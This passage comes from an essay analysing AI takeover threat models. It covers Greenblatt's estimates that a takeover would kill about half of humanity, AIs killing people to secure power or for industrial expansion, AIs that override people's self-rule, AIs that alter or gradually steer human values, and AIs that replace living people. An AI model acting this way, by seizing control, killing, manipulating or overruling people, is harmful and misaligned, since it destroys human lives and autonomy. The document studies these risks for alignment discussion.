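### When a small motive is not enough

These estimates assume that the AI is patient, has no rivals and attends to small matters. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that one of these assumptions fails and industrial expansion kills large numbers of people despite the AI's small motive to keep them alive.

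Greenblatt thinks an AI would be too impatient to wait if a month's delay made it lose much more than a millionth of what it wanted. Even mild impatience would pass that threshold. An AI that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year, as a human investor might, would lose about 0.4 per cent by waiting a month, so care for humans with a weight of a billionth would be about four million times too weak to make it wait. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of the value would have faded for them by the time they succeeded and they would be more willing to accept deals from humans.

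Competition can also make an AI lose more by waiting. Suppose two AIs have equal factories, each doubling in size every month, and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to what they have built. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, its share falls from half to a third, a loss of a sixth of the universe. If both paused, they would together lose only 15 trillionths of it. They could agree to do this, but Greenblatt acknowledges that they might be unable to coordinate.

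Finally, an AI might have a small motive to keep people alive and never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never satisfy their tiniest priorities well, because even something that needs few resources takes effort to arrange. He thinks AIs might do better if they were already running a vast industrial project and could add the shelters to it. He considers this kind of neglect possible but unlikely.

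Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motive exists at 85 per cent, and the chance that it exists and is sufficient at about 70 per cent, because it could fail in these ways. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a motive with a weight above a thousandth, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles.

A small motive protects people much less during the takeover itself. If killing most people raised an AI's chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent, sparing them would mean giving up one per cent of everything it hoped to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. An AI could therefore kill billions of people to win and then take good care of the survivors, without any change in how much it cared.

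### How much sunlight people would need

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky answered people who thought that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system contains so much else. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's daylight would mean giving up about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light. Proportionally, this is like asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, and Yudkowsky expects that Arnault would refuse.

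He did not think people could buy their daylight either, since the AIs could probably produce more with it than people could offer in return. He also expected the AIs to want all the light. Developers train AIs to solve harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence, and an AI with a hundred goals would probably have at least one it could pursue a little better with more energy.

His figure for the light is correct. Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of the Sun's output. A billionth of that output would supply about twice Earth's normal daylight. A trillionth would supply only about 1/450 of it, which would make noon about as bright as a dimly lit living room, too dark for crops to grow.

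But a trillionth of the Sun's output is still about 48 kilowatts for each of eight billion people, plenty for life in enclosed habitats. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If crops turned one per cent of the light they received into food, feeding a person would take about 10 kilowatts of light. Turning a third of the remaining light into electricity would give each person nearly 13 kilowatts, several times the average rate at which people use energy today. Yudkowsky noted that keeping everyone's body running would take about 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cut people's share of the Sun's light from a billionth to a trillionth could therefore keep everyone alive, but only in enclosed habitats.

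A trillionth of the Sun's light is far less than a trillionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that the AIs would also have the rest of the universe, which makes Earth's daylight something like 10<sup>20</sup> times smaller as a share of their wealth. If they could reach 10<sup>20</sup> stars, a trillionth of their resources would be a hundred million stars. An AI willing to spend that much on people could eventually give them all those stars, but it would not delay its expansion by more than about two days to save people's lives now.

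Earth's matter may be harder for people to keep than its sunlight, because Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets and the AIs' first factories would already be there. A reader told Greenblatt that starting from the Moon and then Mercury could be much slower than using Earth. Greenblatt replied that the AIs could build at full speed until they had enough industry for shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then continue. This would keep the delay short, but people would lose Earth.

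Leaving a gap for daylight would also take some care. A gap in a shell of collectors at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across to let through all the light that Earth normally receives, because the Sun is much wider than Earth. About 30,000 times as much light would pass through the gap as reached Earth, and the AIs would need more collectors further out to catch the rest. The shell would also give off heat, and one commenter pointed out that this would bring Earth about as much energy as sunlight does. Receiving both would warm the planet by roughly 50 degrees Celsius unless the AIs directed the heat elsewhere or shielded Earth from it. An AI that had learned to value only sunlight on Earth might leave the gap but let everyone die from the heat.

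Several commenters disputed the comparison with Arnault. One calculated that he had given around 100 million dollars to charity, so it would have been right to predict that he would spare a little for the less fortunate. Others answered that he chooses his own causes, and that an AI might prefer to help the millions of earlier AIs that led to it. Another said that people would only be asking to keep what they already had, which most of us find easier to grant than a request for money.

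Yudkowsky had already narrowed his argument in a follow-up. He said that Arnault could easily spend 77 dollars on something he wanted, and claimed only that a large fortune gives Arnault no reason to spend it on something he doesn't want. The argument therefore shows that people could not count on getting daylight merely because it would take few of an AI's resources, but not that an AI which cared about people would take their daylight. Such an AI would still compare the resources needed for daylight with those needed for anything else that satisfied its care, and enclosed habitats need far less light.

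### Reserves, archives, uploads and simulations

Whether people survive some of these arrangements depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On bodily views, a person is a living organism, or at least a living brain, and lasts only as long as that organism or brain does. On psychological views, a person survives if their memories, character and intentions continue in the right way, even in a computer. Some people believe a person has a soul, whose survival may depend on neither the body nor the memories.

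An AI would put people in a reserve only if it valued living human bodies, or at least did not accept copies in their place. The reserve could be the whole Earth, a habitat in orbit or a sealed shelter. On all of these views, people would survive there as long as the AI did not alter their minds, but they might have no say in how they lived.

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought that AIs would never give up the matter needed to keep human bodies alive. He assumed that each person needed 100 times their own weight in matter, or about eight tonnes, to live in minimal comfort. Made into an ideal computer, that much matter could do more in one second than all of today's computers could do in three billion years. The lost computation would be enormous in absolute terms, but eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. An AI willing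 to set aside a fixed share of its resources for people could easily spare that much, while an AI that compared every tonne with its best alternative use would refuse.

An AI that valued people mainly as information could scan everyone's brain and never run the scans. It might do this because it disliked losing data, or because it hoped to sell people to aliens one day. One of Greenblatt's readers thought an AI hoping to sell people would prefer scans to living people, since scans would suit the widest range of buyers and the AI could rebuild people's bodies and surroundings later if a buyer wanted them.

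On bodily views of personal identity, people whose brains the AI destroyed by scanning would already be dead. On psychological views, they would be more like patients under an anaesthetic, who survive if someone wakes them and otherwise never have another experience. Greenblatt counts scans that nobody ever runs as deaths. He expects such deaths to be rare, because running some of the scans would take so few resources that any motive to do so would be enough. But an AI that cared only about keeping the scans would have no such motive.

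An AI that valued human minds but did not care what they ran on would run the uploads. Many people who hold a psychological view of personal identity would say that the uploaded people had survived. On a bodily view, those people would be dead and very accurate copies would be living in their place. Nobody knows whether a computer emulation of a brain would be conscious, and if it were not, the uploads would experience nothing.

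Copying makes even the psychological view hard to apply. Suppose the AI scans Maria and runs two uploads from the same scan. Both remember her childhood, but they are two different people, so they can't both be her, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that strict survival matters less than most of us suppose, and that having someone continue our memories and character can be about as good. People who agree with him may not mind being uploaded, but his argument won't comfort those who think of themselves as living bodies.

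The method of uploading might matter too. If an AI replaced Maria's neurons one at a time while she stayed awake, she might feel more confident of surviving than if it scanned her brain and destroyed it. But gradual replacement would almost certainly take longer, and delay takes up more of a small budget than anything else.

An AI that ran uploads would also have to decide what they experienced. If it valued pleasant or ordinary human experience, but not contact with the real world, it could put them in a simulation without telling them. They might live much better there than in a bare shelter. One of Greenblatt's readers doubted that most people would choose the shelter once they understood the alternatives. Another reader suspected that many people, including religious people who expect their souls to live on, would find all of this more frightening than an ordinary death.

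Simulations would also be easy to restart. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI responding to a plea to spare Earth. It explains that simulations would suit its research better and that it will return humanity to 1999, before AI had influenced people much. People would lose their memories of the years since then, and anyone born after 1999 would not be in the simulation. If the AI restarted the simulation every 20 years, each restart would erase everything people had done and learned in it, and even on a psychological view it is hard to say that those people had survived. The AI might not need scans for such research, since it could make new humans.

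### Counting the dead

Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about 50 per cent of people now living, on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years as a result of the takeover. Simulated humans who do not descend from people now living would not count as survivors.

Most of the extinction risk in his estimate, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion. About five more come from AIs killing people to gain or keep power, and about four from AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points to the average.

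Greenblatt already counts unwelcome uploads as deaths. He says that also counting all other uploads made without informed consent would make little difference to his figures, because he expects most efforts to keep people alive to respect what they want. One reader thought it very unlikely that they would. The reader argued that keeping people exactly as they are would be a narrow target for an AI that was only slightly nice, and that the AI might decide it knew better than they did what they would want after a month's thought.

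The estimate of 50 per cent therefore depends on what kind of care the AIs have. If the reader is right, and half of the people Greenblatt counts as survivors would be uploads who rejected what had happened to them, the share of people dead would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of extinction might hardly change, because under his definition a single person who accepted being uploaded would be enough to prevent it.

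In another reply, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something equally bad to them, from about 25 to 35 per cent. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. He also thought it only about 35 per cent likely that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to use a ten-billionth of their resources to keep them alive. That share would allow a delay of six to seven months, which is probably enough for shelters but perhaps not for keeping the Earth intact. He was more hopeful about trade, although a buyer might want people for a zoo.

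People could also consent to uploading because the AI had left them no good alternative. The same reader imagined an AI that makes people choose between dying, living in poor conditions, and uploading to live a thousand times better. Most would probably choose uploading, even though they would have preferred the life the AI had taken away.

Approval after the event is even harder to interpret. Suppose the AI scans Maria without asking her, and a month later the upload says it is glad. If the upload is Maria, and the AI has not changed what she wants, this is good evidence that she accepts what happened. If Maria died when the AI scanned her, the upload can report only that it likes its own life. Before scanning her, the AI would have to work out whether Maria would regard the upload as herself if she fully understood what would happen.

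## Could people be safe and comfortable and still not get what they want?

Suppose an AI lets people go on living on Earth in their own bodies instead of scanning or simulating them. Nobody is hungry, hospitals cure nearly everything and there are no wars. This would still take very little of the AI's resources. But people might want something that the AI's idea of human good leaves out, and more food or better medicine would not make up for it.

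### Comfort without self-rule

Leila wants to quit her job, move to the coast and open a school. The AI correctly predicts that the school would fail and that she would be lonely, so it finds her a pleasant job nearby and does not let her move. It also makes all the decisions that her town council and her government used to make, and makes them well.

An AI like this has learned to value good outcomes for people, such as health and contentment, but not their ability to decide things for themselves. Current training methods could plausibly produce this error. When someone asks a language model to plan her week, she rates the plan highly if it looks good, and she doesn't mind handing over the decision because she can ignore the plan. Thousands of such ratings would teach a model that people like good plans, but very little about how people feel when they cannot refuse one.

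Leila's life may meet the welfare standard, at least if welfare doesn't include autonomy. It fails the standard of stated wishes, because she said she wanted to go. It also fails the standard of informed preferences if she would still want to go after reading the AI's prediction. Many people would, just as people write novels and open restaurants knowing they may well fail.

The AI might correct part of this error by letting people run their own lives while it kept control of public decisions. Leila could then open her school, but she and her neighbours could not change a law or decide whether anyone might leave Earth. A voter in a country of fifty million has almost no power on her own now, but she can try to persuade the others, and together they can remove a government. After a takeover, people could not overrule the AI even if they all agreed.

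### What the reservations provided and what they took away

In the nineteenth century, the United States government confined many Native American peoples to reservations and agreed to provide for them there. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, for example, promised each Lakota over the age of four who settled on the reservation a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day for four years. It also promised teachers and a doctor.

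Federal officials called agents ran the reservations and gradually took over decisions that residents had made for themselves. Residents needed an agent's permit to leave. Congress authorised reservation police in 1878, partly because the chiefs' authority had weakened. Within three years the police had 870 officers and men on 49 reservations, according to the Rutherford B. Hayes Presidential Library's *United States Indian Policy During The Late Nineteenth Century*. The government also set up courts to "civilize" the residents. *Courts of Indian Offenses, Courts of Indian Resistance* lists traditional dances, plural marriage and funeral rites among the practices these courts treated as offences.

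A National Park Service history describes how the government urged people to leave their camps, build cabins far apart and ignore their traditional leaders, under the slogan "Every man a chief". Government agents controlled the police and the courts. When these failed to make people conform, the agents withheld rations, which usually made them at least appear to conform. An AI that supplied everything people needed could put the same pressure on them by withholding it, though an AI that really cared whether they ate would be reluctant to do so.

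The comparison fails in several ways, and the most important is motive. *The Indian Office during the Civil War* explains that for most of the century the main goal of government policy was to end Native Americans' legal title to their land. The reservations are therefore weak evidence of what someone would do if they cared about people but misunderstood what was good for them. Individual agents may be a closer match. According to Fayles (2022), historians long portrayed them as corrupt or cruel, then began to find benevolent exceptions. But even a benevolent agent had powers that the residents had not given him.

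People on the reservations were also often hungry and unsafe, whereas an AI could easily provide plenty. But the government had much less control than an AI would have. Lax (1983), in *The Diversity of Assimilation*, compared the Kiowas, Comanches, Southern Cheyennes, Southern Arapahoes, and Santee and Yanktonais Sioux, and found that native traditions persisted despite the government's policy. Officials could forbid a dance, but they could not watch everyone or stop people from wanting to dance, while a superintelligent AI might be able to do both.

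### Changing people to suit the AI

If an AI values people having what they want, it can satisfy that value by giving them those things or by making them want something else. The value is flawed because it depends on how well people's wants are satisfied but not on whether those wants are still their own. The AI's other preferences then determine which changes it makes.

Suppose the AI prefers people to be agreeable. Leila's brother Sam is stubborn and quarrels with her about politics every Christmas. The AI makes him a little less stubborn, and Christmas becomes much nicer. Sam is happier, says he is glad of the change, and would choose it again. His life now satisfies his stated wishes and revealed preferences, and his welfare has improved on most lists of what makes a life go well.

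Under the standard of informed preferences, wants that an AI has altered don't count, so the test is whether Sam, as he was before the change, would have agreed to it after thinking it over. If he would have refused, the AI has failed him, even if he is cheerful afterward.

Some alterations pass this test. Someone with severe depression may want above all to feel differently about her life, and an AI that cured her would be doing what she wants. Her cure differs from Sam's because she chose it and it served her own aim.

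### Holding people to the values of the 2020s

*If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of an AI that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s. The AI's error is to treat values as fixed when they change over time. Judged by people's stated wishes, it would do quite well at first, because it would be enforcing what most people believed at the time.

An AI's fixed rules would suit people less well as people changed. Britain in the 1820s allowed slavery in its colonies and let few men and no women vote. If an AI had fixed those arrangements in place, we would now regard it as a tyrant, and we have no reason to think that people in the 2020s are the first to get everything right. Ten thousand years would contain 400 generations of 25 years each, and only the earliest would live under values they had helped to form.

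A society held to the values of the 2020s fails the standard of informed preferences because people could not act on anything they had learned since. Some fixed rules would be welcome, such as a permanent ban on torture, and many countries make their constitutions hard to amend for similar reasons. But nearly all of them allow amendment somehow, and most people in the 2020s would want their descendants to be able to correct them. An AI that enforced the decade's other values but left out this one would not have copied the values of the 2020s correctly.

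### Steering how people change

An AI could avoid this error and let people's values develop, but not care which values they end up with. Its other preferences would then determine how it influences those values. If it likes people to be obedient or fond of chess, it might arrange their schools and conversations to make each generation slightly more so.

A very slight influence can change what most people think if it is steady. Suppose half of all people hold some opinion, and in each generation the AI raises the odds of holding it by 1 per cent. After one generation the share rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which nobody would notice. After 400 generations the odds are 1.01<sup>400</sup>, or about 53 to 1, so 98 per cent of people hold the opinion.

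Everyone grows up under the influence of others, such as parents, teachers and advertisers, but these influences point in different directions and partly cancel out. If the 1 per cent nudge went up or down at random in each generation, then after 400 generations the share would typically still be within about five percentage points of half. A single AI that controlled everything could push in the same direction in every generation.

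Steered people, like the creatures in Soares's reply to Christiano, would agree to each step, so every generation would meet the standards of words and choices. They would meet the standard of informed preferences only if they approved of how they came to hold their opinions, including the AI's part in it. Some might approve, and might even be grateful, if they learned that the AI had nudged them towards patience. But the AI would have nudged them towards any other quality it happened to like.

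### The experience machine

In all of these outcomes people could be quite happy, and some would never know that anything was missing. Philosophers have long asked whether that matters, and the best-known thought experiment on the question involves a tank.

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. The user floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years, she comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose her next two years of experiences from a large library. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

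Nozick expected us to refuse to plug in, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, so plugging in is "a kind of suicide". And the machine confines us to a world made by people, with no contact with anything deeper. If he is right that we would refuse, something besides our experiences matters to us. This would refute hedonism about welfare, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself.

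Nozick then imagined other machines that would supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine turns its user into whatever sort of person she wants to be. A result machine produces in the real world any result that she would have produced. He thought that these would still leave something out, and he was most disturbed by all such machines' "living of our lives for us".

An AI that looked after people would often be more like the result machine than the tank. If Leila wanted a school on the coast, the AI could build a real one, attended by real children, before she had done anything. She would not be deceived, but the AI would have founded the school instead of her. Sam's case resembles the transformation machine, except that the AI chose what Sam would become. Nozick's users could reconsider every two years, but people could not if an AI enforced the values of the 2020s for ever.

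### What people say about the machine

Nozick did not survey people about his scenario, but later researchers did. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 77 per cent of 1,642 professional philosophers said they would not enter the machine and 13 per cent said they would.

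People may refuse the machine because they value reality, or because they prefer to keep whatever life they have. To tell these apart, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told undergraduates that they had been in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. He gave each version of the story to 24 students. Thirteen wanted to leave when the story did not describe their real life, only three when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 12 when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

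De Brigard concluded that people were attached to the status quo, and that their refusal to enter Nozick's machine was no evidence that they valued reality. His samples were very small, and he did not give Nozick's own scenario to any of his students. His students would also have lost everyone they knew by leaving the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much losing other people matters. Of 140 Americans offered a place in a machine, 42 per cent thought that they should accept. Among another 101, who were told that their families and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent thought so, which suggests that much of what people value in reality is the other people in it.

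To reduce status quo bias, Weijers had also asked students to choose for a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in an experience machine and half outside it, and has been much happier inside. Of 82 students, 54.5 per cent chose the machine for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that these students might value reality but value Boris's happiness more. When Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose the real life.

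The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* argues that Rowland's study is badly flawed because people could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If people had thought the lives equally good, they should also have split about evenly between them. His result therefore seems to be good evidence that most people value reality for its own sake, though the earlier results show that many would give it up for enough happiness.

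An AI with plenty of resources would rarely have to make people choose between happiness and the real world, since it could make them happy in the real world. An experiment by Hindriks and Douven (2018), also described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may be more relevant. They found that 29 per cent of people would enter the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that made them feel just as good. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so it resembles a mild version of what the AI did to Sam. Even more people, 89 per cent, would take a pill that improved their general functioning. So most people do not object to being different, at least when they choose it.

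Hardly any of these experiments test whether people mind losing the power to decide. Weijers came closest, almost by accident, with two versions of the Boris story. In the 2011 version, he told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 (60 per cent) chose the machine. In the later version, which produced the 54.5 per cent, people in the machine only felt as if they were making decisions. A difference of six points between samples of this size could easily be chance, so the comparison does not show that real decisions matter a great deal to people.

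People tend to adapt to poor conditions and to become attached to the status quo. Both tendencies are reasons to discount the approval of those who have grown up under an AI's care.

### The case for the contented ward

Hedonists can explain well why people dislike the idea of being looked after. Every ruler so far has had their own interests and has known less about their subjects' lives than the subjects themselves, so people who gave up the power to decide usually suffered for it. On this view, self-rule is valuable as a protection. If an AI reliably made people happier than they could make themselves, they would no longer need that protection, and those who were content in its care would lack nothing that was good for them.

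Most people tie well-being to feelings more closely than many philosophers suppose. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that people's judgements of whether someone is doing well or has a good life depend far more on how the person feels than on outside conditions. In one of their stories, a cheerful man did not know that his family and friends despised him. Learning about the deception made people judge his life worse, but his cheerfulness still counted for more.

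In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues asked 1,128 people to rate lives from 1 to 7. One group read about Jenny, who happily teaches ballet in a small town but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. Another group read about a Jenny who has that life in Paris but is miserable. Across this and similar stories, the happy people who lacked what they wanted scored 5.6 on average, and the unhappy people who had it scored 3.7. In a separate study of 1,253 people, describing someone as happy instead of sad raised the rating of his life by 2.8 points, while describing him as having the career he had always wanted raised it by about one point.

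People think that getting what one wants makes a life better, but that being happy matters more. However, Jenny lacks fame, and nobody has forbidden her to move to Paris. The studies do not show how people would rate her life if someone had forbidden the move.

Even if hedonists are right about welfare, people can want things that do not make their own lives go better. A woman may spend her old age nursing a difficult husband and not want to leave, though she knows she would be happier if she did. If Leila wants to run her own life whether or not it makes her happier, a hedonist can tell her that she would be no worse off giving up that control, but she still would not have what she wants.

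### Better than death, but how much better?

Most people would probably prefer a secure but limited life to dying. Redwood Research estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people, so being kept safe and fed seems fortunate by comparison.

What people will accept depends on the alternative. De Brigard's students were much more willing to stay in the experience machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, although the life in the machine was the same. When Nozick returned to the subject in 1989, he ruled out comparisons with lives of torture because he was asking whether life in the machine would be the best life. If we ask wards whether they would rather be dead, nearly all may say no, but we would learn very little about whether they have the life they want.

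Health economists can measure the gap with a method called a standard gamble. Death has a value of 0, and the life Leila would choose for herself has a value of 1. The value of her life as a ward depends on the highest risk of death she would accept to exchange it for the life she would choose. If that risk is 10 per cent, her life as a ward is worth 0.9 to her, and if it is 70 per cent, 0.3. Both values are higher than that of death, but at 0.3 the AI has given her less than a third of what she wants.

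People would probably give very different answers. Some have risked their lives to escape slavery or bring down a dictator. Far more have lived under dictators without rebelling, perhaps because they highly valued a quiet life, or perhaps only because they thought a rebellion would fail. The gamble also has to be put to people whose wants the AI has not altered, because Sam is now so agreeable that he would take no risk to get his old life back.

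Yudkowsky and Soares think even a terrarium full of happy people would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because humanity could have filled the stars with "love and laughter and life". Leila might not feel this as her own loss, since she only wanted a school by the sea. Nearly all the people who would have lived among those stars have not been born.

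## Would the care attach to living people or to humanity as a kind?

Someone can be fond of a kind of thing without being attached to any particular example. A gardener who loves roses may dig up an old bush to plant a healthier one. An AI that cared about humans in this way might want the world to contain thriving people but not object to losing the ones already here. People who hope a powerful AI would care about humanity, however, usually picture it caring about them, their children and their friends.

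### Two values that seldom disagree

Give everyone now alive a score for how well the rest of their life will go, from 0 for someone who dies today to 10 for someone with a long and excellent life ahead. One possible caring value adds up the scores of the *N* people alive at the takeover:

individual value = *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u*<sub>*N*</sub>

Another depends only on how much human flourishing exists, whoever enjoys it:

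kind value = number of people alive × their average score

In ordinary life, the welfare of living people and the welfare of humanity as a kind rise and fall together. A doctor who cures Leila's pneumonia raises both, and a famine lowers both. If an AI's training contained only cases like these, we could not tell from its behaviour which of the two it had learned to value.

The two values can differ once an AI can make new people. Suppose eight billion people have an average score of 6, so both values are 48 billion. The AI kills everyone painlessly and grows eight billion new people with better health and more cheerful temperaments, who average 8. The individual value falls to 0 because everyone included in it is dead, while the kind value rises to 64 billion.

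An AI might well care both about living people and about humanity as a kind. If it multiplies the individual value by *a* and the kind value by *b*, replacing everyone loses it 48*a* and gains it 16*b*, in billions, so it will do this only if *b* is more than three times *a*. If the new people averaged 6.6 instead of 8, *b* would have to be more than ten times *a*. Some concern for individuals therefore protects them well from being replaced for a small improvement, but it protects them poorly if the AI's scale has no upper limit. If new people could score 600, *b* would only have to exceed about a hundredth of *a*.

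Keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion into space. An AI that cared only about humanity as a kind could avoid the delay by storing human DNA, letting everyone die while it built its industry, and growing a new population afterwards. Avoiding the delay would be a much better reason to let people die than making room for others, since an AI with a whole universe to use would rarely need to kill people to make room.

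Suppose such an AI would be fully satisfied by eight billion people flourishing for a billion years, and that it would take 50 years to restart humanity if everyone died. Letting everyone die would then reduce that flourishing by only one part in twenty million. Pausing for a month to build shelters would lose about 15 trillionths of what its other goals could gain, so the AI would pause only if its care for humanity had a weight above about 0.0003. If it cared about the living individuals instead, a weight of about 15 trillionths would be enough, which is twenty million times smaller. The hope that a tiny amount of care would save people therefore depends heavily on the care being for the people themselves.

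An AI that cared about humanity as a kind could also replace people without killing anyone. It could decline to cure ageing, because replacing an old person with a baby would not reduce what it values. In little more than a century, almost everyone now alive would be dead. Some people would refuse a cure anyway, but those who wanted one would lose decades or centuries of life.

Caring only about the people alive at the takeover has its own fault, because a child born the next day would matter to the AI only if one of them cared about her. Soares described even a good outcome of an AI's care for existing people as "ultimately-childless". An AI could avoid this by caring about each person from birth onwards, which would still give it no reason to create people for its own purposes.

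### Why care might drift towards the kind

Soares has argued that an AI's liking for humans would protect them only if it liked having them around more than anything it could make by rearranging the same matter. Another commenter on LessWrong illustrated this with dogs. People love dogs, but with enough power they might make dogs more obedient and less messy, and some would be just as happy with robots. But most people would not take their friends apart to build friends they liked better, however much power they had. The commenter thought AIs were much more likely to care about humans the way people care about dogs.

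In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Habryka wrote that he would probably come to give beings who happened to be alive in 2022 no special consideration over others who could have been alive and seemed "cooler" to him. He thought an AI that cared about something human-like would probably care most about an exaggerated ideal of a human. For a language model, that ideal might be a mind even better than ours at producing internet text, though he called this example very speculative.

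Christiano took Habryka to mean that people who reflected for long enough would want to destroy existing weak agents and replace them with something better. Habryka said this was not quite his view, since losing any special concern for the living was only one of many ways concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preferences" might break down. He gave the analogy of someone from a pre-modern society who might be shocked that we do nothing for the gods in the sky. We don't feel we have betrayed our values, because we no longer think those gods exist.

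The comparison is weak in one respect. People stopped making offerings to sky gods when they learned that the gods did not exist, but an AI will never learn that Leila does not exist. It might decide that the idea of a person who lasts over time is confused, as some philosophers have. Even then, the comfort Parfit offered depends on someone continuing our memories and character, and a happier stranger would not continue Leila's.

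In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt asks whether AIs might want to kill or alter living people because humans are so prominent in their training. He considers this less likely because AIs that reflected would probably endorse "something less specific" than a concern with the state of people now alive. He uses this argument to explain why AIs would probably not be hostile, and doesn't apply it to kindness. But if reflection makes a hostile motive less specific, it could do the same to a kind one, and the AI might end up caring about happy minds in general.

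But a motive can become less specific and still protect living people. The principle "each person matters for her own sake once she exists" contains no names or dates, and it is about as simple as "human flourishing is good". So a preference for simple, general values would not by itself lead an AI to care about humanity as a kind.

Greenblatt also disagreed with Habryka about people. He thinks most humans would, on reflection, want to preserve existing people who preferred not to die, even for nothing in return. He said he might accept the end of existing copies of himself if the resources had a better use, but partly because he would agree to that now. By contrast, one of his readers at Redwood Research doubted that many aliens would compensate AIs for keeping humans alive, because they would have to be sad about the loss of humanity in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could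 not make up for.

### The actual cows

Christiano mainly answered that people care about the actual cows, not just about having cow-shaped objects in a field. He did not believe that humans would "collectively stamp out 99%" of their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to reflect. He thought that utilitarians typically give equal consideration to existing creatures and to those nobody has created yet, but that very few other people do.

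Dairy farming is an awkward case for him. A cow can live for about twenty years, but farmers usually slaughter her after a few years of milking, when her yield drops or she fails to get pregnant. They call the young cow that takes her place a replacement heifer. Many farmers are fond of their cows and call a vet when one is ill, but they still replace them.

Christiano allowed for this by saying that people kill cows when it meaningfully helps them with another goal, but not for arbitrarily insignificant reasons. That seems true, since a farmer who would gain only a penny by killing a healthy cow would probably let her live. Christiano's example supports the claim that a mind can care a little about particular creatures, which is all he needed to answer the prediction that AIs would be completely indifferent. It gives less reason to expect that this care would protect them whenever a better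 replacement was available.

### When would a replacement be good enough?

Philosophers have argued about replacement for decades, mostly with animals, future generations and works of art in mind. Classical utilitarians, who count only total happiness, object to it least. Nebel (2021) points out in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that their theory can require us to end a life worth living in order to create another one. A caretaker that followed this theory would replace Leila whenever doing so would increase total happiness, side effects included.

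The philosopher Peter Singer, known for his defence of animals, accepted part of this in the 1970s. He argued that painlessly killing an animal with no sense of its own future may not be wrong if an equally happy animal takes its place. He thought self-aware beings were different, because they have plans and wishes for the rest of their lives that a newcomer cannot fulfil. A caretaker that agreed with him would not replace Leila, who wants to open a school. It might replace a newborn baby, unless it cared about what the parents wanted. People would also have to trust it to recognise human plans as plans, however simple they seemed next to its own.

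In 1973, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". A caretaker that followed Narveson could never treat a new person's happiness as compensation for Leila's death. It would also see nothing wrong with humanity ending when the last person now alive dies, as long as nobody minded. But most people would mind, so it would have good reason to let them have children.

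*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) also defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Its example is someone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. In Cohen's view, this person has treated the statue as a mere container for beauty. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* separates three grounds for the bias. We can value something as the particular thing it is, we can value it because of our relationship to it, and we should accept some things as they are instead of always trying to shape them.

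A caretaker with Cohen's bias would keep Leila even if it could make someone a little happier in her place, though a large enough improvement could still outweigh the bias. The bias could also protect the wrong thing. Nebel imagines All Souls, an Oxford college and one of Cohen's favourite examples, turning itself into a Christian rock label. If the label had some value, a rule of preserving existing valuable things would give us a reason to keep it and no reason to bring back the old college. If an AI had made Leila's brother Sam more agreeable, the same rule would favour keeping the new Sam.

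Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. An AI that valued historical significance might treasure the generation that built the first AIs. But just as a museum can treasure Roman coins without needing every one, the AI might protect a few famous programmers while replacing Leila.

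Nebel discusses Samuel Scheffler's view that the bias is based on attachment. Scheffler holds that we have reason to preserve the valuable things we personally value, and that we can become attached only to things we are acquainted with. This explains why Leila's friends would not exchange her for someone they had never met, but it gives her little protection from a caretaker that has never got to know her. Nebel objects that we also have reason to preserve things we don't personally value, such as other people's children.

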